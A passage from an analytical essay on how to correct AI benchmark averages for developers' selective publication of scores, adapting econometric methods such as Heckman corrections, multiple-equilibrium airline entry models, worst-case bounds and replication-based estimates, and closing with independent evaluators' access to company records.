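AI companies' private reasons are unlikely to be independent. Two developers may both leave out a benchmark because they heard the same rumour that its questions are faulty. In *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, De Paula and Tang (2020) allow for such shared reasons by comparing decisions across similar situations. Their example is married couples deciding when to retire, since couples in the same area may follow the same convention. They would compare one spouse's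 decision in one household with the other spouse's decision in a neighbouring household.

For AI, an analyst could pair similar benchmarks and compare one company's decision on the first with another company's on the second. A rumour about one benchmark wouldn't affect this comparison, but a shared convention about how to read blanks would. Under de Paula and Tang's assumptions, any correlation implies more than one equilibrium. A positive correlation indicates strategic complements and a negative one indicates substitutes. The main weakness is that a rumour about a whole family of benchmarks would also produce a correlation.

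The noise model suggests another check. Bertomeu and colleagues predict that in the equilibrium with little disclosure, firms disclose less as the cost rises and more as noise rises. Both effects reverse in the equilibrium with a lot of disclosure. If some groups of developers followed one pattern and some the other, that would be evidence of two equilibria. Analysts can estimate part of the noise in a benchmark from its number of tasks and the variation between runs, but not how much buyers misunderstand the scores.

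All these tests need better records than are publicly available. *Evaluation Cards* lists 35 developers with reported results, but its data format makes the date of an evaluation optional. Without dates, an analyst can't tell whether one company decided what to publish before or after seeing another's score. And if companies ran different evaluations, their publication decisions could look related when only their evaluation schedules were related.

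Sudden changes in what companies report might also be evidence of several equilibria. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models come without scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, or MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Readers no longer expect these scores, so leaving them out doesn't hurt a company, as in a lenient equilibrium. But several leading models had already scored above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer distinguished the best models, and companies would have lost interest in it even if there had been only one equilibrium.

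OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified comes closer to a deliberate change of equilibrium. OpenAI also recommended that other developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. This resembles the neologism described earlier, because OpenAI told readers how to interpret a blank. If other companies followed, readers would find it harder to treat their blanks as bad news. However, the benchmark's known faults gave companies a good reason to drop it, whatever readers thought of blanks.

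A cleaner test would change only readers' expectations. For example, a popular comparison site could start prominently marking missing scores for a random selection of benchmarks. If companies then published results they had been holding back, that would show how much their decisions depended on readers' beliefs. Showing that there were two equilibria would also require companies to keep publishing such results after the site removed the marks.

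## Which corrections allow for several equilibria?

Economists studying airlines have developed two corrections that still work when firms are in different equilibria. The first makes no assumption about which equilibrium occurs and produces a range of estimates. The second infers hidden market conditions from the way firms' decisions move together. Using either on AI evaluations would require a list of the results developers withheld. The first suits AI better because it allows for developers that look at their scores before choosing what to publish.

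### Possible outcomes instead of predicted ones

In the earlier example with scores of 50, 60 and 80, developers always publish an 80 and always withhold a 50, but they may publish or withhold a 60, depending on the equilibrium.

That is enough to narrow down the true mean. Suppose half the releases are in each equilibrium, but the analyst doesn't know this. Out of 100 tests, developers publish fifty scores of 80 and twenty of 60, for an average of 74.3, and withhold the other 30. No developer would withhold an 80, so each withheld score must be a 50 or a 60. The analyst can conclude that the true mean, which is actually 69, lies between 67 and 70.

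Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model of this kind incomplete because it allows more than one outcome. An incoherent model sometimes allows none, as when developer 1 wants to publish only if developer 2 doesn't, while developer 2 wants to publish only if developer 1 does. Whatever the two do, one of them would rather change its decision.

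Economists used to rule out both problems by assumption. Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that the usual conditions required at least one player's action to have no effect on the other's payoff, which removed the interaction researchers wanted to study. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) kept the interaction in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* and let each airline affect its rivals differently. They obtained the set of parameter values that could have produced the observed pattern of airline entry, rather than a single estimate.

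### Heckman's model with two developers

Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021), in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, added outcomes to this approach. They describe their model as a version of Heckman's with several decision makers. For two developers, with the same symbols as before, it becomes

s₁ = 1 if γ′w₁ + δ₁s₂ + u₁ ≥ 0, and s₁ = 0 otherwise

s₂ = 1 if γ′w₂ + δ₂s₁ + u₂ ≥ 0, and s₂ = 0 otherwise

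y₁ = β′x₁ + ε₁ and y₂ = β′x₂ + ε₂

The new terms are δ₁, the effect of developer 2's publication on developer 1's gain from publishing, and δ₂, the effect of developer 1's publication on developer 2's gain. If both are zero, the model splits into two ordinary Heckman models. As in Heckman's model, the errors are jointly normal.

In the airline version, a carrier decides whether to serve a market, and the outcome is its share of passengers. The outcome equation also includes the ticket price, which the carrier chooses. The AI equivalent of the price would be a scaffold or computing budget that the developer picks for its announcement. The equation doesn't need that term if the test procedure is fixed.

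Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are both negative, so each developer is less keen to publish if the other does. For some values of u₁ and u₂, either developer could then be the only one to publish. Let A₁ be the set of values for which "only developer 1 publishes" is the sole equilibrium, and M₁ the set for which it is one of two. For any number t,

P(ε₁ ≤ t and A₁) ≤ P(ε₁ ≤ t and only developer 1 publishes) ≤ P(ε₁ ≤ t and A₁) + P(ε₁ ≤ t and M₁)

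The analyst can measure the middle term for any trial value of β, because ε₁ is the published score minus β′x₁. The outer terms come from the model. The exact probability depends on how often developer 1 is the one to publish when the errors fall in M₁. The equilibrium selection rule determines this share, and the analyst knows nothing about that rule, so the share could be anything from zero to one.

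In the earlier example of strategic substitutes, the limit on a developer's reluctance was 0.7 if its rival was silent and 0.4 if its rival published. The possible outcomes are then:

| Outcome | Sole equilibrium | One of two equilibria | Possible share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 16% | – | 16% |
| Neither publishes | 9% | – | 9% |
| Only developer 1 publishes | 33% | 9% | 33% to 42% |
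| Only developer 2 publishes | 33% | 9% | 33% to 42% |

The 9% in the third and fourth rows refers to the same benchmarks. If an analyst saw developer 1 publish alone on 45% of benchmarks, these limits on reluctance would be wrong.

Suppose developer 1 has a true mean of 60, a standard deviation of 8 and a ρ of 0.6, and its score and reluctance are unrelated to developer 2's. The inequality for scores of 60 or less then implies that developer 1 publishes such a score, while developer 2 does not publish, on between 10.9% and 15.8% of benchmarks.

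Suppose each developer publishes in half of the cases with two equilibria, and which one publishes is unrelated to the scores. Developer 1's published scores average 64.6 when both publish and 62.7 when it publishes alone, or 63.3 overall. If the two developers behave alike, the analyst can work out the limits of 0.4 and 0.7 from how often both publish and how often neither does. The analyst can then use the averages and spread of the scores to place developer 1's true mean between about 58.6 and 61.6.

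The lower figure would be right if developer 1 published the better half of its scores in the cases with two equilibria, and the higher figure would be right if it published the worse half. Comparing whole distributions, as Ciliberto and colleagues do, could narrow this range. The range applies only to the average, and a single withheld score needs separate bounds.

### What the airline study did

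Ciliberto and colleagues used data from the second quarter of 2012 on 8,163 one-way markets between the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. The six carriers were American, Delta, United, US Airways, Southwest and a group of smaller low-cost airlines. Of 48,978 combinations of carrier and market, 22,445 were active.

To estimate the model, they start with trial values for all the parameters and simulate the hidden factors many times. For each draw, they solve for every equilibrium among the 64 possible combinations of carriers and note whether there is one or several. They then check whether the observed outcomes fall within the simulated limits, and search for the parameter values for which the outcomes violate the limits least. The published estimates are ranges of values that the data cannot reject.

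In the full model, unlike the simple one above, the hidden demand and cost factors affect profit directly, so a carrier can enter a market because it knows demand for its flights will be high. This feature suits AI, since a developer can publish a result because it knows the score is good.

The method still needs an instrument that affects one carrier's entry costs without affecting its rivals' costs or the demand for its flights. Ciliberto and colleagues use the number of nonstop routes the carrier flies from the destination airport. They argue that passengers care about a carrier's network at the airport they start from, where they collect frequent-flyer points. For AI, the instrument could be a change in one company's reporting template, but not an outside evaluator's capacity, which affects every developer at once.

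Allowing for carriers' choice of markets raised the median markup from about $31 to about $55 a ticket. The model matched the exact set of carriers in 31% of markets and individual carriers' decisions 74% of the time. It predicted that about 4.5% of markets would have no service, but 8.7% had none. Multiple equilibria were less common in these estimates than in the 2009 study, which helps keep the ranges narrow, but AI developers' decisions might overlap more.

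### Using decisions that move together

Aguirregabiria, Iaria and Sokullu (2026) show in *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* that the ordinary publication probability can fail to correct for selection even with one equilibrium. A firm's threshold for entering depends on hidden facts about its rivals, so two markets with the same entry probability can have different selection biases.

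They solve this by estimating entry probabilities separately for each hidden market state, meaning everything that is common knowledge among the firms but unknown to the analyst. The state can include which equilibrium the firms are playing. The central assumption is that the firms' decisions are independent of one another once the observed traits and the hidden state are fixed, which is called conditional independence. Any tendency for firms to enter the same markets that the observed traits don't explain must therefore come from the hidden state.

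For publication, let f_k be the share of benchmarks in state k and P_jk(x) the chance that developer j publishes in that state. The probability of a particular pattern of decisions is

P(s₁, …, s_J | x) = Σ_k f_k × Π_j P_jk(x)^s_j × (1 − P_jk(x))^(1 − s_j)

Suppose there are two states. In the favourable one, the benchmark suits current training methods. Everyone in the industry knows which benchmarks do, but the analyst doesn't. An instrument makes developers less likely to publish in the favourable state and more likely to publish in the other.

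| | Favourable state | Unfavourable state | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmarks | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| True mean | 64 | 54 | 60 |
| Publication rate before | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Publication rate after | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Average published score before | 64 | 54 | 62 |
| Average published score after | 64 | 54 | 61 |

Heckman's method is no use here because the overall publication rate doesn't change. The pattern of decisions does change: if three developers all behave this way, the share of benchmarks on which all three publish falls from 31.8% to 24.2%. If their decisions were independent, that share would be 21.6% both before and after the change.

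Working out the two states from such patterns requires at least three developers. With two developers, there are three independent numbers, which are each developer's publication rate and how often both publish. The model has five unknowns, which are the share of benchmarks in one state and each developer's publication rate in each state. With three developers, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. For three states, the condition that Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite requires five developers.

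Once the analyst knows the rates, the bias in the average published score is

m × f₁(P₁ − P₂) / P

where P is the overall publication rate and m is the amount by which the favourable state's true mean exceeds the overall mean. The multiplier on m is 0.5 before the change and 0.25 after it, which gives two equations:

62 = μ + 0.5m

61 = μ + 0.25m

The solution is m = 4 and μ = 60, the correct mean. Monotonicity fails in this example, but the method doesn't need it.

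Aguirregabiria and colleagues applied the method to 19,544 combinations of route and quarter in 2012 and 2013. They chose three hidden states, with shares of 38%, 34% and 28%. The correction reduced the median Lerner index (the markup as a share of the price) from 43.4% to 37.7%.

Without hidden states, a rival's presence at the two airports seemed to have little effect on a carrier's decision to enter. With two states, the deterrent effect was four to seven times as large and statistically significant. The first model had understated the effect because it left out conditions that attract every carrier. Likewise, if all AI developers like the same benchmarks, an analyst could miss that one company's publication discourages another's.

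The number of states is a weak point. The entry data supported two, but the demand equation fit best with four. With four states, the demand estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those with no correction. Three is a defensible compromise, but an analyst with less data on AI would find the choice even harder.

### Why the airline results point in opposite directions

Ciliberto and colleagues' correction raises the estimate of airlines' market power, while Aguirregabiria and colleagues' lowers it. The table puts both results on the same scale, using the fact that in these models the markup as a share of the fare is one divided by the size of the price elasticity.

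| | Ciliberto and colleagues | Aguirregabiria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One quarter of 2012 | Eight quarters, 2012–13 |
| Flights | Nonstop and connecting | Nonstop only |
| Hidden factors | Mostly separate for each carrier | Shared by all carriers |
| Needs a pricing model to estimate demand | Yes | No |
| Separate terms for each airport | No | Yes |
| Markup without correction | 14% | 43% |
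| Markup with correction | 25% | 38% |

The results are compatible. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that selection can bias estimates of market power in either direction, depending on how hidden demand and costs are related. That relationship may also differ between connecting and nonstop flights. The estimates were 29 percentage points apart before correction, so the data and the other assumptions matter more than either correction.

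Aguirregabiria and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by trying six corrections on their own data. The estimated markups ranged from 21% to 42%, with Heckman's method at 31%. All six corrections lowered the markup from the uncorrected 43%, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the method. An analyst correcting AI scores should expect the same and report the results of several corrections.

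### Assuming which equilibrium occurs

A simpler option is to assume an equilibrium selection rule. Lee and Salanié do this for two firms deciding whether to enter a new market, where in some cases either firm could be the only one to enter. They assume that firm 1 enters in those cases if another unobserved factor is below a threshold, which can depend on the instruments. Thresholds then determine every outcome, so their method for several thresholds applies, but the instruments must shift one more threshold.

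Molinari describes other rules economists have used. Some give each equilibrium a probability that is either fixed or depends on observed traits. Others let the incumbent or the most profitable firm move first. She warns that the choice of rule can change the results and that theory and data may not show which one is right. Bertomeu and colleagues' test, which favours the equilibrium with the least disclosure, would be another candidate.

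The data can sometimes reject a rule. In the example with two developers, if developer 1 always had priority, it would publish alone on 42% of benchmarks, but the actual figure is 37.5%. A coin toss fits that figure and gives the correct mean of 60. A rule that favours developer 1's better scores also fits it but gives a mean of 58.6, so the analyst could easily pick the wrong rule.

For AI, the most natural rule is that the company launching first decides first, since launch dates are public. This is reasonable when companies react to one another's announcements, but less convincing when launches are days apart or when companies add results to a system card later. Launch dates also can't be used to tell whether readers are strict or lenient about missing scores.

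Economists have also avoided the problem by studying only what all the equilibria have in common. In the example, 75% of benchmarks have exactly one developer publishing, although which developer it is can depend on the equilibrium. This approach helps explain how many developers publish, but correcting a particular developer's scores requires knowing when that developer would have published.

### How well the methods suit AI developers

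The biggest obstacle for Aguirregabiria and colleagues' method is that developers know their own scores, while the method assumes that a firm's private reasons for entering are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose three developers each publish 40% of their results, choosing independently on the basis of their own scores, with ρσ at 4.8. All three publish on 6.4% of benchmarks, the same share as if they chose at random. The method would find a single state and make no correction, even though the average published score is 4.6 points too high. Aguirregabiria and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect selection that does not affect how firms' decisions are related.

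It would also fail in the earlier example where half the releases were in a strict equilibrium and half in a lenient one. It could detect the two equilibria, but it would again make no correction because the true mean is 60 in both.

An analyst could instead calculate an inverse Mills ratio for each equilibrium and average them, weighting each by its share of the published scores. Neither airline paper uses this method. It gives the right answer in principle, but in that example the instrument changes the average ratio only from 0.351 to 0.361, so with 100 published scores at each value of the instrument, the corrected mean would have a standard error of more than 30 points. To be useful, the instrument would have to affect the two equilibria very differently.

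Ciliberto and colleagues' method handles selection on a developer's own score, but it assumes that each firm knows its rivals' hidden factors as well as its own. That assumption is plausible once a rival's model is on sale and anyone can test it, but doubtful when two models launch in the same week.

The method also treats most hidden factors as separate for each firm. This is unrealistic for AI developers because they share benchmarks, and leaked questions can raise everyone's scores at once. Adding a separate term for each benchmark would help, unless the leak benefited some developers more than others.

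The analyst also has to know whether decisions are substitutes, as airlines' decisions are, or complements, as developers' may be. Otherwise, the analyst has to allow for both, which widens the range.

Both airline studies had only six carriers or groups of carriers, so having few developers isn't a problem in itself. But those carriers made decisions in thousands of markets. The closest equivalent of a market here is a benchmark, and Baack and colleagues found only 231 benchmarks in a year of announcements, 85 of which appeared in more than one developer's. Both airline methods also treat each market as a separate game, whereas a company decides about many benchmarks at once, and readers remember what it left out last time.

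Finally, anyone can find out whether an airline serves a route, so a blank in the airline data means the airline doesn't serve it. Ciliberto and colleagues could also list the plausible entrants by checking which carriers already operated at both airports. American Airlines qualified in 71% of markets and served 39%. The AI equivalent would be a list of the developers that had run each benchmark.

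### What a usable dataset would contain

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every completed evaluation, published or not | Separates withheld results from tests nobody ran |
| Dates of the test, the model release and publication | Shows which rival scores the developer could have seen |
| Model version, benchmark version and test setup | Ensures that scores are comparable |
| Every published score, with the number of runs | Supplies the outcomes and reveals best-of-several reporting |
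| Events that affect one developer's reporting but not its rivals' | Supplies the instruments |
| Outside reruns of a random sample of withheld results | Checks whether the correction works |

A trusted third party could hold the list of evaluations and release only the number of withheld results for each type of model and benchmark. Those counts would be enough for an ordinary Heckman correction. The methods in this section need more detailed data because they depend on which developers published results on the same benchmark.

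A list of which developers ran each benchmark would also help the analyst estimate how a developer behaves on its own. Where only one developer had run a benchmark, no rival could respond with a score, so Ciliberto and colleagues' model reduces to an ordinary decision by a single firm. The analyst could study those cases first, then turn to benchmarks that several developers had run.

The dataset would also have to be large. In the example with favourable and unfavourable states, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 8 within each state and the analyst knows the publication rates exactly. With 100 published scores before the change and 100 after, all on different benchmarks, the corrected mean would have a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the original bias. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,600 scores before and 1,600 after, many times the number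 of benchmarks that developers announced in 2025.

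## What can be learned without trusting the correction?

Without Heckman's correction, an analyst can still work out a range that must contain the true mean, no matter how developers choose what to publish. The range is too wide to be very useful when developers withhold most of their results. Assumptions can narrow it, but someone eventually has to measure the missing scores to find out whether any method works. When two economists ran this check on exam results in Michigan, Heckman's method did worse than no correction at all.

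### Worst-case bounds

In group A of the earlier example, developers published 40% of their results, and the published scores averaged 64.6. On a scale from 0 to 100, the withheld scores could at worst all be 0 and at best all be 100. The true mean therefore lies between

0.4 × 64.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 25.9 and 0.4 × 64.6 + 0.6 × 100 = 85.9

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990. Their width is the share of missing scores multiplied by the length of the scale, here 60 points. A larger sample with the same publication rate would not reduce the width.

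These bounds don't require an instrument, normal errors or single crossing, and they hold whatever mixture of equilibria developers are in. They also don't depend on why a score is missing, so an analyst who wants the average over every cell can apply them to a public table without knowing which tests developers ran. But most cells in such tables are blank, which makes the bounds wide. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, only 7.6% of cells are filled, so the bounds would be 92 points apart.

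An instrument narrows the range even if it breaks monotonicity. If groups A and B have the same true mean, that mean must lie within both groups' bounds. Group B, where developers published 80% of results, has bounds of 49.3 and 69.3. These fall inside group A's, so they apply to both groups.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The next table shows what an analyst could conclude about group A under different assumptions about the withheld scores.

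| Assumption about the average withheld score | Range for the true mean |
|---|---|
| None | 25.9 to 85.9 |
| At least 25, the result of guessing on four-option questions | 40.9 to 85.9 |
| No higher than the average published score | 25.9 to 64.6 |
| No higher than the published average, and at least 50 | 55.9 to 64.6 |

The last row might be reasonable if the developers' previous models averaged 50 on the same tests. It could still fail, because new models sometimes do worse than old ones, as Claude Opus 4.7 did at finding several items in a long text.

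The assumption that withheld scores are no better on average than published ones suits ordinary benchmarks, but it fails for weapons tests if developers withhold high scores. With a true mean of 60, ρσ at −4.8 and a publication rate of 40%, the published average would be 55.4. The analyst would then put the true mean between 22.1 and 55.4, a range that excludes the actual value of 60.

The assumption can also fail when every developer prefers to publish its better results. Suppose half the results come from weak models with a true mean of 50 and strict readers, so their developers publish 90% of them. The other half come from strong models with a true mean of 70 and lenient readers, so their developers publish 10%. With ρσ at 4.8, the published averages are 50.9 for the weak models and 78.4 for the strong ones. All the published scores together average only 53.7, because most come from the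 weak models, while the withheld scores average 66.3. An analyst who pooled the results would conclude that the true mean was at most 53.7, when it is 60. Applying the assumption to each group separately gives a correct upper limit of 64.7.

### Trimming the larger group

The economist David Lee published a method in 2009 for comparing two groups with different amounts of missing data. Suppose a developer uses a new training method on a random half of its models, and it adds 5 points to every score. To promote the training method, the developer publishes 80% of those models' results but 40% of the others'. With the same σ and ρ as before, the published averages are 66.7 with the new training method and 64.6 without it, a difference of only about 2 points. Worst-case bounds on the gain are −32.5 and 47.5 points.

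Lee's method compares only the results that the developer would publish either way. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, explain that Lee's method relies on monotonicity, which here means that the developer would publish with the new method everything it would publish without it. The 40% of results that the developer publishes without the new method then correspond to half of those published with it. The analyst doesn't know which half, so they discard the highest-scoring half in one calculation and the lowest-scoring half in another. The remaining scores average 60.8 and 72.6. Subtracting 64.6, the average without the new method, puts the gain between −3.8 and 8.0 points.

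Without monotonicity, the developer might withhold some results under the new method that it would otherwise have published, perhaps because higher scores on a cybersecurity test would attract scrutiny. As few as 20% of all results might then be published whether or not the new method was used, the smallest overlap possible with publication rates of 40% and 80%. The analyst would have to trim both groups, and the range would widen to about −13 to 17 points.

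Lee's bounds also leave out any result the developer would withhold in either case. They can help show whether a training method works, but they can't recover a model's average score.

### Bounds without an instrument

Honoré and Hu obtain a narrower range by keeping most of Heckman's model. They don't require an instrument or normally distributed errors, but they still assume a threshold rule for publication, hidden factors with the same distribution in both groups, and an effect β that is the same for every result.

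Imagine drawing a curve of the published scores for each group, with the area under each curve equal to its publication rate. Subtracting the right value of β from the scores in the 80% group removes the effect of the training method. The only remaining difference is that the developer publishes more in that group, so its curve can't be lower than the other group's at any score. In symbols,

f₀(c) ≤ f₁(c + β) for every score c

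where f₀ is the curve without the new method and f₁ the curve with it. The data rule out any β that breaks this inequality somewhere. In the training example, values from about −0.1 to 5.0 remain. The upper limit is exactly the true effect, and Honoré and Hu prove that this always happens when errors are normal and ρ is positive.

They tried the method on American wage data from 2003 to 2016, comparing third-generation Mexican-Americans with non-Hispanic whites in four south-western states. The table shows the difference in log wages, where a difference of 0.01 is a wage gap of about 1%.

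| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Honoré and Hu's range | −0.086 to −0.080 | −0.109 to −0.097 |
| 95% confidence interval for that method | −0.107 to −0.046 | −0.134 to −0.085 |
| Heckman's model, maximum likelihood | −0.078 | −0.113 |
| Heckman's model, two-step | −0.013 | −0.084 |
| Lee's bounds, high-school graduates only | −0.210 to −0.041 | −0.249 to −0.074 |

The ranges are only 0.006 wide for women and 0.012 for men. Lee's bounds are far wider, but they cover only people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma and don't adjust for age or experience, so the widths aren't directly comparable. For women, the two-step estimate is well outside the range, which Honoré and Hu take as a reason to doubt the normality assumption.

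Chance error matters more here than the width of the range. Even with almost 128,000 women in the analysis, the confidence interval is ten times as wide as the range. An analyst with a few thousand benchmark scores would have much more chance error.

The method's main advantage for AI is that it allows hidden factors to follow any distribution. Some developers can therefore be in a strict equilibrium and others in a lenient one, the situation in which Heckman's correction detected almost no selection, but the mix of equilibria must be the same in the groups being compared. The assumption of a constant effect is also doubtful near the top of a benchmark's scale, although converting scores to log-odds would help. Like Lee's bounds, the method compares groups and does not give the overall level of their scores.

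### Trying several values of ρ

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because striking results are more likely to reach a journal. In the late 1990s, the statistician John Copas argued that the data usually contain too little information to estimate ρ, the correlation between the errors in Heckman's model. He suggested a sensitivity analysis, which means fixing ρ at several values and seeing how the answer changes. In later work on medical trials, where nobody knows how many studies went unpublished, he varied the assumed publication rate.

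The table does both for the published scores in group A, which have an average of 64.6 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Each cell gives the true mean that Heckman's model implies.

| Assumed publication rate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.6 | 61.6 | 57.8 | 50.2 |
| 40% | 64.6 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| 80% | 64.6 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 62.0 |

Suppose a buyer needs an average score of at least 60. If developers published 80% of their results, the models pass no matter how selective the developers were. If developers published 40%, the models pass only if ρ is at most 0.6. The buyer can ask whether ρ could plausibly be above 0.6, which is easier to discuss than a single corrected score.

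The buyer can't learn from the table which value of ρ is right, and the table still relies on the assumptions that errors are normal and developers are equally selective. If developers are in different equilibria, the table can exaggerate the bias, as it would in the earlier example where half the developers published 90% of their results and half published 10%.

### Estimating publication rates from reruns

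In a 2019 paper on bias in scientific journals, Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy proposed estimating the chance that a study is published. One of their two approaches uses replications, in which other researchers repeat published studies. If researchers run the same study twice, a high result followed by a low one should be as common as the reverse. But if journals favour high results, a high original result followed by a low replication will be more common among published studies.

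Suppose a noisy AI test gives either 60 or 70, and an outsider repeats the same test for each published result. In 30 cases the published score is 70 and the rerun gives 60, while in 10 cases the published score is 60 and the rerun gives 70. The developer must be three times as likely to publish a 70 as a 60. If the published scores are 120 70s and 40 60s, their average is 67.5. Counting each 60 three times corrects the average to 65.

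Unlike Heckman's correction, this approach doesn't need a list of withheld results. It also works with several equilibria if they are unrelated to the models' quality, because the analyst needs only the average chance of publishing each score. But it can't recover scores that developers never publish. It also needs many reruns, and Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond had only eight. Most benchmarks vary by just a few points between runs, so the analyst would have to compare scores of 70 with scores of 68, then 68 with 66, and so on, and the errors would add up.

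Andrews and Kasy's other approach uses the distribution of published results across many studies. For example, a shortage of results just below the usual threshold for statistical significance suggests that journals reject such results. A shortage of AI scores just below the previous record would similarly suggest selective publication. The approach also compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that the true effects are unrelated to precision. For AI, this would mean assuming that models do equally well on short and long benchmarks, which is hard to defend because short benchmarks often contain harder tasks.

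### Eight corrections tested on exam scores

In 2007, Michigan began requiring high-school students to take the ACT, a college entrance exam. The share taking an entrance exam rose from 64.1% in the 2005 cohort to 98.5% in the 2008 cohort. Each cohort had almost 100,000 students. Garlick and Hyman (2021), in *Quasi-Experimental Evaluation of Alternative Sample Selection Corrections*, used the change to test eight methods of correcting for sample selection. They applied each method to the 2005 scores and compared the results with an ordinary regression on the nearly complete 2008 scores, after adjusting for differences between the two cohorts' backgrounds.

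Students who chose to take the exam in 2005 scored on average 1.3 points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the whole cohort would have. But an estimated 24% of those who skipped the exam would have beaten the median student who took it, so it would have been wrong to assume that all the missing scores were low.

The eight methods were:

- an ordinary regression with no correction
- the tobit model, which assumes a strict cut-off
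- Heckman's normal model, with and without instruments
- four flexible methods that do not assume normal errors

The flexible methods first estimate each student's chance of taking the exam, using either a flexible formula or the choices of similar students. Some then model the selection bias as a curve that depends on that chance. Others compare students whose chances are nearly equal, so that the bias cancels.

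The instruments were the driving distance to the nearest test centre and severe weather before exam dates. Moving both from one extreme to the other changed the chance of taking the exam by 10 to 13 percentage points. Garlick and Hyman could check the exclusion restriction because all students also took a state exam at school. After they accounted for students' backgrounds and other test scores, the instruments had no significant relationship with state exam scores. Few AI analysts could run an equivalent check unless outsiders reran the evaluations.

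The table shows the average squared error in the estimated relationships between students' characteristics and their scores. Lower is better.

| Method | Student background only | Plus school and district data | Plus other test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Tobit | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Normal, no instrument | 7.54 | 2.22 | 1.75 |
| Normal, with instruments | 2.26 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
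| Curve, flexible formula | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curve, similar students | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Equal chances, flexible formula | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Equal chances, similar students | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

None of the corrections was clearly better than leaving the estimates uncorrected. Most of the flexible methods did better than the normal ones, and the normal model without an instrument was the worst in every column. With background data only, that model estimated that students from low-income families scored 2.2 points higher than others of the same sex and race, while the complete data showed that they scored 2.9 points lower. Without correction, the estimate was that they scored 1.8 points lower, and the normal model with instruments gave a gap of only 0.1 points.

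Garlick and Hyman give two main reasons why the normal model failed. The errors were not normal, and a linear combination of the other variables explained 94% to 98% of the variation in the inverse Mills ratio, even with instruments. When they combined the instruments with a more flexible model of who took the exam, or replaced the ratio with a more flexible curve, the average squared error fell by almost half.

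Better data helped more consistently than a better correction. Adding school and district data reduced the error for seven of the eight methods. Adding other test scores reduced it further, but this gain is less certain because it mostly disappeared when Garlick and Hyman put all the variables on the same scale.

They also bounded the income gap. Manski's widest bounds ran from −4.4 to 3.1 points and Lee's from −3.6 to −0.3. Both contained the right answer, and Lee's at least showed that low-income students scored lower, which the normal model without an instrument got wrong.

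The success of the uncorrected regression may not carry over to AI. Students had to decide whether to take the exam before they knew their score, whereas developers can see a model's score before deciding whether to publish it. The table also covers relationships, such as the income gap, and not the overall average, which was too high without a correction. In an earlier version of the study, Garlick and Hyman did compare estimates of the average, and found that the corrections did about as well as ignoring selection. The study uses only one dataset, but it is large and has real missing scores, so it deserves more weight than simulations designed to satisfy Heckman's assumptions.

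### The same test for AI

The Michigan study had to assume that the 2005 and 2008 students were alike apart from measured differences. An AI version could avoid this weakness because outsiders can test the same models whose scores are missing, as long as those models remain available.

The researchers would first list every pair of model and benchmark that interests them, including pairs with no published score. They would fit each correction to the developers' published scores and give its predictions to a third party. An independent evaluator would then test a random sample of the pairs. Kawano and colleagues recommend this kind of sample, in which every item has a known chance of being chosen, because researchers can't tell from the observed data whether a model of the selection process is correct. The researchers could sample pairs without published scores at a higher rate than the others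 and adjust for that afterwards.

The evaluator should also rerun some published scores. A different scaffold could lower every score by several points, and without these reruns the researchers might mistake that drop for an error in the correction. They should report the average error separately for published scores and blanks, and check how often the predicted ranges contained the measured scores.

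In group B of the earlier example, a method that ignored selection would predict an average of 61.7 for the withheld scores, when their true average is 53.3. By measuring 50 of these scores, the researchers could estimate the average error to within about 2 points, easily enough to detect this 8.4-point error. They would need about 185 scores to detect an error of 1 point. In practice they would need more, spread over many developers, because one company's decisions are not independent of each other.

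They would also need the developers' records to know which tests the developers had run. Suppose half the blanks in group B were withheld results and half were tests that nobody had run, whose true scores averaged 60. The blanks would average 56.6, so if a method predicted the withheld scores perfectly, its predictions would look 3.4 points too low.

Developers have less reason to withhold a score that an outsider may soon measure, so the researchers should fit the corrections to scores published before they announce the scheme. They should choose the rule for selecting benchmarks in advance but draw the sample only after the models are fixed, so that developers can't train towards the chosen tests. A good result would support using the correction on reporting from before the announcement, but not necessarily on later reporting, because developers might have moved to another equilibrium.

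### Evaluators inside AI companies

Independent evaluators gained much better access to company records in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR had already begun working there. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

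Such access could solve the problem of the missing list, because evaluators could see which tests a company ran and what it left out. METR has already made a related comparison for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reading a private version of the report alongside the public one. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

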